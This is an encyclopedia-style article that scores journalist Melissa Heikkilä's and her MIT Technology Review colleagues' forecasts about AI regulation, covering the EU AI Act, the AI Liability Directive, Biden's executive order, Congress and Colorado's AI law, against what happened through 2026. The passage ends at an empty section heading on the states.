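# Melissa Heikkilä's forecasts of AI regulation, and how they held up

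## What was forecast, who wrote it, and how to score it

Melissa Heikkilä is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI), including its regulation. She wrote about AI policy and politics as an AI correspondent at Politico Europe, according to her MIT Technology Review staff biography, *Melissa Heikkilä*. In May 2022 she joined MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She left for the Financial Times in January 2025, according to Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkila as AI correspondent*.

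While at the magazine, she co-wrote four forecasts for its "What's Next" series. Three are editions of its general list of AI trends, published each year around New Year. The fourth, published in January 2024, dealt only with law and policy. It came out between two of the busiest years AI lawmaking had yet seen, and enough time has passed to check its predictions against what governments did.

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is one of two measures that come up repeatedly in these forecasts. It is the European Union's general law on AI, and it sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. *AI lang syne*, a review of 2023 from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices that pose an "unacceptable risk" and puts strict requirements on high-risk systems, meaning AI used where it can seriously affect safety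 or rights, such as in education, hiring or policing. Limited-risk systems need notices and labels, and the makers of minimal-risk systems may sign up to voluntary codes. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Heikkilä and her colleagues used the older name, "foundation models".

The other measure is Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the federal government. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can withdraw it. Biden directed many departments, including Commerce, Energy, Treasury, Labor and Homeland Security, to assess and address the risks of AI in their own fields, as the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon explained in *AI Regulation*.

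### The four forecasts

| Forecast | Published | Writers | Place of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| List for 2023 | December 2022 | Heikkilä, Will Douglas Heaven | One of four bets |
| List for 2024 | 4 January 2024 | Heikkilä, Heaven | Set aside as obvious |
| 2024 regulation forecast | 5 January 2024 | Tate Ryan-Mosley, Heikkilä, Zeyi Yang | The whole article |
| List for 2025 | January 2025 | Heikkilä, Heaven, James O'Donnell | None of the five picks |

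The word "annual" therefore fits only the general list. Heikkilä has only one known forecast specifically about regulation, and it covers a single year. The list for 2025 appeared weeks before she started at the Financial Times on 27 January, and she has no known later year-ahead forecast on AI law at either publication.

The list for 2023 carried the strapline "our four big bets for 2023". Christian copied the strapline and byline in *What's next for AI*, a blog digest of that winter's predictions. One bet concerned regulation. A year later, in MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI in 2024* (2024), the writers summarized it as the bet "that policymakers would draw up tough new regulations". The other three were that chatbots would learn to handle images and sound as well as text, that open-source startups would put pressure on the big technology companies, and that AI would change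 the drug industry.

For 2024 the writers deliberately dropped regulation from the list. They explained that they had decided to "ignore the obvious", which included the prediction that "Regulators will grow bolder". Heaven signed the items on video generation and robots. Heikkilä signed the other two, on chatbots that ordinary users can customise and on election disinformation.

The regulation forecast, published the next day, covered at length what the list had left out. Ryan-Mosley, Heikkilä and Yang argued that lawmakers had agreed on a vision in 2023 and that 2024 would be "the year policies start to morph into concrete action". The Boston Global Forum, a think tank, reprinted the American and European passages as *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?* (2024). The reporters were much more specific about Europe than about the US Congress. They wrote that makers of foundation models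 would have one year to comply after the European law entered into force, and other technology companies two. On Congress, they wrote that "it's not clear what exactly will happen".

Regulation was no longer on the list for 2025. The five items were virtual worlds, models that "reason", AI in science (Heikkilä's item), AI companies' work for the military, and competition for the chipmaker Nvidia. O'Donnell's item on Nvidia discusses US export controls and tariffs, but as factors affecting the chip market.

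### Who wrote what

The items in the 2024 and 2025 lists are signed, but the regulation forecast has three names at the top and no signatures on its individual passages. In her newsletter, which the trade magazine Government Technology ran as *Four Lessons from 2023 Point to Future of AI*, Ryan-Mosley described the forecast as "a story with my colleagues Melissa Heikkilä and Zeyi Yang" and said she wrote the American passage. Heikkilä probably wrote the European one, since Yang was MIT Technology Review's China reporter and Heikkilä had covered AI policy for Politico's European edition before joining the magazine.

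So the European passage is probably hers. This is an inference from the reporters' beats and careers, and it could be wrong in detail, because three reporters on one story read and rewrite each other, and editors do too. It is good enough for deciding whose judgement a European forecast mostly reflects. But it would be unfair to give Heikkilä sole blame for a wrong forecast about Congress or sole credit for a correct one about China.

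### How the magazine marked itself

Each January the list opened with its writers' short report on the previous year's picks. Of the four bets for 2023, they gave two a "check", called the one on open-source startups half right, and said it was too soon to judge the one on drugs. The bet on regulation got a check, for which they cited Biden's executive order and the AI Act, which the EU had "finally agreed in December".

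MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI in 2025* marked the four trends on the general list for 2024, giving three a check and one a plain miss. Neither that article nor any known later one marked the regulation forecast, although that forecast contained more dated and checkable statements than all the lists combined.

The writers scored some of their own forecasts generously. Heikkilä's item on customised chatbots was about web tools from OpenAI and Google that let people with no coding skills build small chatbots for their own needs. Her example was an estate agent who feeds in old listings and gets new ones back. A year later the writers gave themselves the point, saying "we were talking about what everyone now calls agents". Agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps on a user's behalf. There is some overlap, but a reader in January 2024 is unlikely to have read the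 item as a forecast about agents, and a score is worth less when forecasters redescribe the prediction as they mark it.

Heikkilä's other forecast, headed "AI-generated election disinformation will be everywhere", was a miss. Her reasons for it were reasonable. A record number of people were due to vote in 2024. Two candidates for president of Argentina had already used AI to make images and videos attacking each other, and faked recordings of a liberal party leader had spread through Slovakia during its election, including one in which he seemed to threaten to raise the price of beer. Making a deepfake (a realistic imitation of a real person's face or voice) no longer took technical skill. The defences looked weak because watermarks for AI images were mostly voluntary and social media platforms were slow to take falsehoods down.

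She did add that it was hard to say how far such fakes had swayed any result. But the heading was a claim about how many there would be, and that forecast failed. "There were many things to wring our hands over this year," the writers conceded in the list for 2025, "but political deepfakes were thin on the ground". They gave no count, so this is the journalists' impression, but it is still better evidence than the checks because they had good reason to prefer the opposite conclusion. Her mistake was to infer that campaigns would flood the internet with fakes because fakes are now cheap to make.

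### A rule for scoring

A fairer test than letting forecasters grade themselves starts with rewriting each forecast as a dated claim. Few sentences in the regulation forecast include a date, so the rest use the end of 2024, based on the title.

The three reporters wrote that in "the most optimistic scenario", bans on certain uses of AI "could apply as soon as the end of the year". Because of these hedges, a later start would not contradict the forecast, though it would have contradicted a flat "will apply". Hedging is no fault, since a forecaster may be unsure, but a hedged forecast that turns out right deserves less credit than a bold one.

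The scoring itself happens twice, once for the end of 2024 and once for December 2026. Forecasters of law often get the direction right and the speed wrong, and a single reading at the end of the year would lump that error together with a plain mistake. There are four possible verdicts:

- **Held:** the claim was true by the date forecast.
- **Held late:** it became true only afterwards.
- **Failed:** it did not come true.
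- **Cannot be scored:** it was too vague, or too hedged, for any event to show it wrong.

"Regulators will grow bolder" belongs under the last of these. It doesn't specify a regulator or an action, and some authority opens a new investigation every year. The election forecast failed at the first reading and still fails at the second, because it concerned the votes of one particular year.

If a measure arrives on time but a new government later scraps it, the forecast of its arrival has still held, and the later reading records the reversal. Some sentences in the future tense are really reports. When the reporters wrote that companies "will have to meet new EU standards", they were describing a text on which negotiators had reached a deal four weeks earlier. Such sentences can still be wrong, so they deserve a check, but getting one right shows careful reading more than foresight.

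### The 2023 bet as a worked example

Restated, the bet is that policymakers would have drawn up tough new regulations for AI by 31 December 2023, a year before the date for the others. The magazine's summary contains no hedge, but it was written in January 2024, when the writers already knew how the year had gone, so their paraphrase may lean towards the result.

The AI Act is the stronger evidence for the "check". An EU law like this starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, each settle on a position. Negotiators then bargain until they have a common text, and both bodies vote on it. The agreement of 8 December 2023 ended the bargaining, which was the politically hard part. The rules were also strict for their time. Popular Science's *EU's powerful AI Act is here. But is it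 too late?* reported that supporters and AI safety experts believed they were the strongest of their kind anywhere. They were legally binding and banned some uses outright, and companies that broke them risked steep fines or the loss of the European market.

However, the Act had not been adopted by the end of 2023. Drafters were still finishing the text, and companies had no new duties under it. The magazine's reporters noted in the regulation forecast that most uses of AI would "get a free pass".

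The executive order is much weaker support. Unlike the AI Act, it was in force, but it mainly directed federal agencies. It did have a meaningful direct effect on some companies, because it told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their safety tests. On 4 January the magazine counted the order towards "tough new regulations". On 5 January, an article that also carried Heikkilä's byline described the American approach that had produced the order as "friendly to the AI industry, with an emphasis on best practices". Ryan-Mosley's newsletter was even blunter about Washington's reluctance to put pressure on the big technology companies. The magazine's two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the one from 5 January fits the order better.

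One verdict from the time disagreed with the magazine's. On 11 October, TIME (2023) reported that that year's "State of AI" report, an annual survey of the field, had found a "lack of concrete progress" by governments on regulation. This is weaker evidence against the bet than it seems, because Biden signed his order nineteen days later and the European deal followed in December. But it does show how close the bet was, since informed observers would have marked it as losing with eleven weeks of the year left.

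The forecast was also a fairly safe one. In its *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems 2022 Legal Review*, Gibson Dunn expected both the United States and the EU to "reach major policy milestones in 2023", and reported that European lawmakers expected a vote in Parliament by March. (Parliament voted in June.) Anyone who followed the subject knew that rules were coming. The risky part of the forecast was the word "tough", which the American evidence does not support.

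The forecast of "tough new regulations" held, on the reading that to draw up a regulation is to write it and agree on it. The deal on the AI Act satisfies that reading by itself, with about three weeks to spare, even though lawmakers had not yet adopted the law. If the writers had promised rules in force, neither of their two examples, Biden's order to agencies and the AI Act deal, would have counted. They would have needed China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023 and which they did not mention. On the stricter reading that a regulation exists only once lawmakers have adopted it, the forecast held late, when the Council gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

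## The European Union: the AI Act, the liability directive and the Brussels effect

Heikkilä probably wrote the European passage of the regulation forecast. In the text that Boston Global Forum reprinted, the reporters expected the member states and Parliament to formally approve the AI Act by the end of June 2024. Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, and the Council followed on 21 May, nearly six weeks before the end of June. The forecast was correct but safe, since negotiators had already settled the text and Parliament had good reason to finish before the European elections in June.

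### The first bans

In the reporters' "most optimistic scenario", some bans could apply by the end of 2024, but they took effect on 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the clause that set entry into force for the twentieth day after publication in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. European Sources Online dates publication to 12 July 2024, so the Act entered into force on 1 August.

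In the optimistic scenario, the bans would apply by 31 December 2024. For that to happen, the Act had to enter into force by 30 June, so it had to be published by 10 June. That left the institutions 20 days after the Council's vote to sign and publish the law. They took 52 days, and did not sign it until three days after 10 June.

Because the reporters hedged, the verdict is "cannot be scored". Without the hedge the claim would have held late, by 33 days.

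The reporters gave building facial recognition databases like Clearview AI's and recognising emotions at work or in schools as two examples of banned uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists both among the eight bans that took effect in February 2025. Authorities could not punish breaches until 2 August 2025. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

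### One year for models, two for everyone else

The table compares the deadlines the reporters gave with the dates in the Act as adopted and as amended in 2026.

| Part of the Act | Forecast | Act of 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | End of 2024 at best | 2 February 2025 | Same, plus a ninth ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | One year | 2 August 2025 | Same |
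| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Two years | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Two years | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The claim about foundation models held, but it left out a concession. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that makers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-4 and Gemini, the reporters' two examples, both qualify, so their makers have three years. The Commission also could not enforce the duties on makers of the most advanced models until 2 August 2026.

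The claim about other companies was incomplete from the start, because under the 2024 Act, makers of lifts, toys, medical devices and other products containing high-risk AI already had three years to comply. For stand-alone systems, such as software for sorting job applications or scoring exams, the claim matched the law until the summer of 2026.

The table's last column reflects the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties.

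The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change mainly to governments' slowness in setting up their national authorities and to late technical standards. The Act states its requirements in general terms. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply, but without one it has to work out for itself what, for example, adequate risk management means. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation.

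It would be harsh to expect a journalist to have foreseen this, because in January 2024 the standards were due more than a year before the duties they were meant to explain would take effect.

Critics disagree about how much the Omnibus changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only bought itself time. In Raposo's view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and postponing them leaves them in place. That is fair for most of the high-risk duties, but not for the whole law. Lawmakers removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. They also tightened some rules. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, lists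 a new ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and a shorter grace period for marking AI-generated content, three months instead of six.

The two-year claim therefore accurately described the law for stand-alone systems at the end of 2024. By December 2026 it had proved wrong for high-risk AI, the part of the Act that the reporters had stressed, although most of the other rules did start on 2 August 2026.

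### How accurately the reporters described the law

The sentences about the Act's contents, which are more reporting than prediction, are broadly accurate. In three places, though, the reporters simplified enough to mislead a reader who relied on their account.

They wrote that police could not "use the technology in public places" without a court's approval for specific purposes. "The technology" sounds like AI in general, but the relevant ban in Article 5 covers only "real-time" remote biometric identification, which means picking people out of live footage by their faces or other bodily traits. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) contrasts this with identification from recordings, such as old CCTV footage. The Act treats that as high-risk but does not ban it.

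Even the ban has three exceptions, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as narrow. The reporters' examples (terrorism, human trafficking and missing people) cover two of them. The reporters omitted the third, the search for suspects in serious crimes such as murder or armed robbery, which is likely to come up more often in ordinary police work. The European Commission's *Recital 35* allows an independent administrative authority, as well as a court, to give the approval, provided its decision is binding. In urgent cases, officers may start using the system first and request approval within 24 hours, according to *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the rules. Article 5, as published by Mishcon de Reya, also requires the police to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, which the reporters did not mention.

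The second simplification concerns models that pose a "systemic" risk. The reporters wrote that it would be "up to companies to assess whether their models are powerful enough" to belong in this group. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has the necessary capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Developers usually estimate this figure as

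training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the line at about 17 trillion tokens.

A company can do this calculation before training starts, and is legally expected to. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and the company must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The reporters' description was wrong on this point, because companies do the first calculation but the Commission makes the final decision.

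They were closer on open source, meaning software that anyone may use, study and change. They wrote that open-source companies were exempt from most transparency requirements unless their models needed as much computing as GPT-4, which fits the rule for general-purpose models reasonably well. But the exemption covers only the products a company releases under an open-source licence. A different rule covers finished AI systems. According to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an open-source system loses its exemption if someone markets or deploys it as a high-risk system, if it falls under a ban, or if it is of a kind that must carry a notice or label.

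### The AI Liability Directive

The reporters also wrote that a second bill, the AI Liability Directive, "will ensure" that people harmed by AI can get compensation. They said negotiations were "still ongoing and will likely pick up this year".

The Commission had proposed the directive on 28 September 2022 to address the difficulty of proving claims over harm caused by AI. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, the usual national rules require the applicant to prove that the bank or the software's maker was at fault and that this fault caused the loss. The second step is hard for someone who cannot see inside the system. The directive would have created a "presumption of causality". Once the applicant had proved a relevant fault and shown that it had probably influenced the software's output, the court would have assumed the causal link unless the company disproved it. Courts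 could also have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. These rules would have made claims easier to win, but "ensure" was too strong, since the applicant would still have had to prove a fault.

"Still ongoing" was also wrong, because lawmakers had suspended their discussions until they finished the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Work resumed in 2024. The Commission sent a revised text in July, and in September Parliament's research service published a study recommending a broader law on software. The legal affairs committee debated the proposal on 5 December. On that evidence, the forecast that talks would pick up was only just right, since neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a negotiating position. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes a general lack of interest among governments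 from the beginning.

The talks then collapsed within weeks. In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Kroet (2025) reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* that Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the bill, called this a "strategic mistake". Voss predicted a "Wild West" that would benefit only the largest technology companies and leave smaller firms facing 27 different national systems. Consumer groups also wanted the directive. The technology industry replied that the EU's revised law on defective products already covered the problem.

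*EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports another defence from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, who said member states would have applied the directive "in different ways". Countries do apply directives differently, since each has to turn them into its own law. But that is an odd reason for having no common rules at all, and Voss was worried about the same fragmentation. A regulation, which applies directly in every member state, would have addressed both their concerns, and Parliament's researchers had suggested one.

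Parliament's internal market committee sided with the Commission, calling the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The Commission formally withdrew the directive on 6 October, and on 3 December the legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. The statement that the directive "will ensure" compensation has therefore failed under both readings.

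The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable without proof of fault for harm to people, but not for lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. The applicant with the refused loan would therefore get nothing from it. Gaps like this have revived the argument over AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, about the case for trying again. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties were openly divided over it later that month.

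### Britain waits

As a contrast, the reporters cited the United Kingdom, which "does not intend to regulate AI in the short term". The government at the time lost power in July 2024. Its Labour successor promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of that year.

None had followed by December 2026 either. The claim held at both readings, and for longer than "the short term" suggested. But the reporters were passing on one government's stated intention, and the claim stayed true because the next government had a different intention and failed to act on it.

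### The Brussels effect

British companies that sell in the EU have to follow the AI Act anyway. The reporters used this to introduce the "Brussels effect", a term from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, for the way EU rules become a worldwide standard because companies want access to the European market. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had inspired copies from California to India, and the EU "hopes to repeat the trick" with AI. That sentence reports a hope, so it cannot be scored, but by late 2026 there is some evidence on whether the hope is coming true.

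The Brussels effect can work through companies, which may find it cheaper to build one product to European standards than to make several versions. The European Commission reports that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and are following it. A developer that checks a model for systemic risks before releasing it in Europe usually sells the same model everywhere else. This is probably the strongest evidence for a Brussels effect in AI, but it comes from an interested party, and the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Since the Commission could not fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose AI until August 2026, nobody knows yet how companies will behave when compliance becomes expensive.

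The other way is for governments to copy the law. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, with extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care, hiring and lending, and some duties for foreign companies. Vietnam adopted a law with risk tiers a year later, and Colorado's 2024 law also singles out high-risk systems. These laws clearly resemble the EU's, but the Korean one is far milder. It has no list of banned uses, and its highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The EU's highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Governments seem more willing to copy the EU's sorting of AI by risk than its heavy penalties.

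Washington has also put pressure on Brussels. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, reported that the Commission put the directive on its withdrawal list after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised regulation at a summit in Paris. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, pointed out that Vance had met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen there. Kroet reported that Wölken asked for the Commission's documents on the decision, got no answer and sued for access. The sequence is suspicious, but European governments had already shown little interest in the directive for more than two years. The delay to the high-risk duties also has a documented European cause, which is that the standards were late. American pressure may have made these retreats easier, but nobody has shown that it caused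 them.

The delays may hurt the EU's influence more than the pressure does. The GDPR applied on schedule from May 2018, and other countries could see how it worked. Governments that want to copy the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have no European experience to learn from yet. The reporters attributed the Brussels effect to "being the first to regulate", but South Korea's duties for high-impact AI took effect in January 2026, and the EU's nearest equivalent will follow more than 22 months later, if the new date holds.

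## The United States: the executive order, Congress and the states

Tate Ryan-Mosley, who wrote the American part of the regulation forecast, had less to work from than the writer of the European part. EU negotiators had agreed on a law with deadlines, while the United States had Biden's executive order, a voluntary framework for managing risk and many bills.

### What agencies did with Biden's order

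Ryan-Mosley expected that "many items detailed in Biden's executive order will be enacted" in 2024. The order gave agencies 90 to 365 days for most tasks. On its first anniversary, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed all of the more than one hundred actions due that year on schedule.

The developers who had to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department also had to disclose their training plans and large computing clusters. The government hired more than 250 AI specialists and gave over 150 research teams access to computing power and other resources. Many of the other actions produced only advice, such as principles for employers, a toolkit for schools and guidance on software that screens tenants.

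The White House was assessing its own work, six days before an election. A more independent check is *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, for which researchers at Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, split the order into 150 requirements and looked for public evidence that each had been met. They could confirm only 11 of the 21 that the White House said agencies had finished by day 90, and 49 of 69 by day 180. Agencies may have met some of the others without publishing evidence. But the 49 confirmed are almost a third of the order's requirements, which is enough to count as "many", so the forecast held.

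On 20 January 2025, three weeks after the year ended, Donald Trump revoked the order along with 77 other presidential orders and memoranda, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records. The Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 to require developers to report every quarter, but it never finished the rule, and the duty to report ended with the order. Regulations that agencies had issued under other laws, such as the health department's rules on discrimination by medical software, did not lapse automatically, because a new administration has to repeal those one at a time. Trump set out his own policy in a second order that January and an "AI Action Plan" in July, which put infrastructure and competitiveness first, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Successfully Complete Actions Under President Biden’s AI Executive Order*.

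The forecast was a good basis for a company's 2024 plans, but a company that went on to build a compliance department around the order would have wasted money. Ryan-Mosley did not warn her readers that the order might not last, although others saw this weakness at the time. Less than three weeks after her article, Turner Lee and Malamud (2024) wrote in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* that without Congress, Biden's policies might prove temporary, "subject to the whims of the next president".

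### The AI Safety Institute

Ryan-Mosley wrote that the new US AI Safety Institute "will be responsible for executing most of the policies called for in the order". This was wrong when she wrote it. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, and its job was testing, evaluation and guidelines. The White House's list of completed work includes work by the departments of Energy, Labor, Education, Defense, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. The claim also fits badly with her previous paragraph, which described "a reliance on different agencies to craft their own rules".

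The institute's most important work in 2024 was signing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that these would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, so that it could study their capabilities and risks and suggest improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. The institute could advise a company to fix a model but could not stop its release.

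Trump's administration kept the institute but renamed it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) described the change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. But MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the core mission was continuing under a new name.

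The centre, which Biden's officials had set up to study the dangers of AI, kept its voluntary testing agreements and its work on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gained the jobs of assessing rival countries' AI and of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which meant resisting laws like the EU's.

By late 2026 the centre's weakness was a bigger problem than its priorities. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre had no permanent leader, a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's) and a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two anonymous former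 officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political interference with test results, while others thought being closer to the president might bring more money.

The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026, but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September Trump also asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Ryan-Mosley had predicted something close to this in the newsletter that Government Technology ran, saying that agencies might write best practices but "empower AI companies to police themselves". She was writing about Biden's agencies, but her prediction has held up better than anything in the forecast's own passage on the United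 States.

### What Congress did in 2024

Ryan-Mosley said it was "not clear" what Congress would do. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, had hinted at new laws. There were also bills on transparency, deepfakes and platform accountability, but it was unclear "which, if any" would gain traction.

None of them became law that year. In May, Schumer's bipartisan working group published a "roadmap" that called for more spending on AI research and left the drafting of laws to committees. In July the Senate passed one bill to let victims sue over sexual deepfakes and another to protect children online, but the House of Representatives voted on neither. A Senate committee approved a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law. Clifford Chance's *AI Pulse Check* (2024) reported that more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked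 Congress to do this before the end of the year. The full Senate never voted on the bill. Congress did include some AI provisions for the armed forces in its annual defence bill. In December a House task force delivered a long report of recommendations.

The claim cannot be scored, because no outcome could have contradicted it. It may still deserve some credit for honesty, and a little arithmetic helps to show how much. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave an event and the result, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not:

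Brier score = (probability − result)²

Lower scores are better. Somebody who gave a general federal AI law a 50% chance of passing in 2024 would have scored 0.25, and somebody who said 10% would have scored 0.01. If "not clear" meant roughly a 50% chance, it was a poor forecast. Only a few percent of bills in Congress become law, and in 2024 each party controlled one chamber. The words "if any" suggest that Ryan-Mosley knew the odds were low, and it would have been more useful to her readers if she had said so.

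Congress later passed a law on one of her three topics. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request.

### Grading AI by risk

Ryan-Mosley was more confident that the United States would sort AI by risk, under a framework like the AI Act's. She cited Chris Meserole, who ran the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He said that NIST had already proposed such a framework and that "each sector and agency" would have to put it into practice.

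NIST's framework, published in January 2023, is a guide to identifying, measuring and reducing the risks of AI, and its use was voluntary outside government. Unlike the AI Act, it has no risk tiers, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

The rules for federal agencies were closer to the European model. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-24-10. It set rules for AI that could affect people's rights or safety, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit. From 1 December 2024, agencies had to assess the effects of such systems before using them, test and monitor them, and generally stop using any that did not meet the requirements.

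Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86% of large agencies had filed a compliance plan or a written statement about their use of AI, whereas only 12% of the agencies covered by a similar requirement in Trump's first term had published plans. But only 14 of the 42 plans specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and 28 listed obstacles such as a lack of money or expertise. Trump's budget office replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept its basic idea, requiring extra safeguards for a single category of "high-impact" AI.

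The forecast was right about federal agencies, where the approach remained in use after the president who introduced it left office. But it was wrong about "each sector" of the economy, because no federal law or rule classified private companies' AI by risk across the economy.

Colorado passed the nearest thing to an American AI Act. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company that sorted job applications with AI, for example, would have had to assess the system's effects, tell applicants about the system and give those it rejected a chance to appeal.

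No company has had to comply with that law. Legislators first moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in April. On 14 May 2026, the state repealed it and replaced it with one that starts on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended while the state's attorney general prepared detailed rules for the new law.

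The business news site PYMNTS argued in *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) that the new law moves the focus from the technology to its effects on people. That is a reasonable reading of the text, but "refines" is a generous description, because Colorado has twice postponed its rules and has yet to apply them to anyone. Like the EU, Colorado found it much easier to define high-risk AI than to make companies address it.

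### The election

Ryan-Mosley also wrote that the presidential election "will color much of the discussion on AI regulation", mainly because of misinformation. In her newsletter, she predicted that generative AI would affect elections "likely in a dramatic and unprecedented way". It did not have that effect, for the same reason that Heikkilä's forecast of election disinformation failed.

Fakes did influence a few rules. In January 2024, robocalls imitating Biden's voice urged some New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. California passed three laws on election deepfakes in September, and a federal judge blocked most of one in October. The claim cannot be scored, because almost any amount of discussion would count as "color".

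The election affected AI policy mainly through who won it. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, a month before the forecast, Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. Ryan-Mosley mentioned the order and the election in the same short passage but didn't tell readers that the order's survival depended on the election. Nobody could have known in January 2024 who would win, but Ryan-Mosley could easily have written that the order would survive only if the Democrats kept the White House, which would have been more useful than anything about deepfakes.

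### The states

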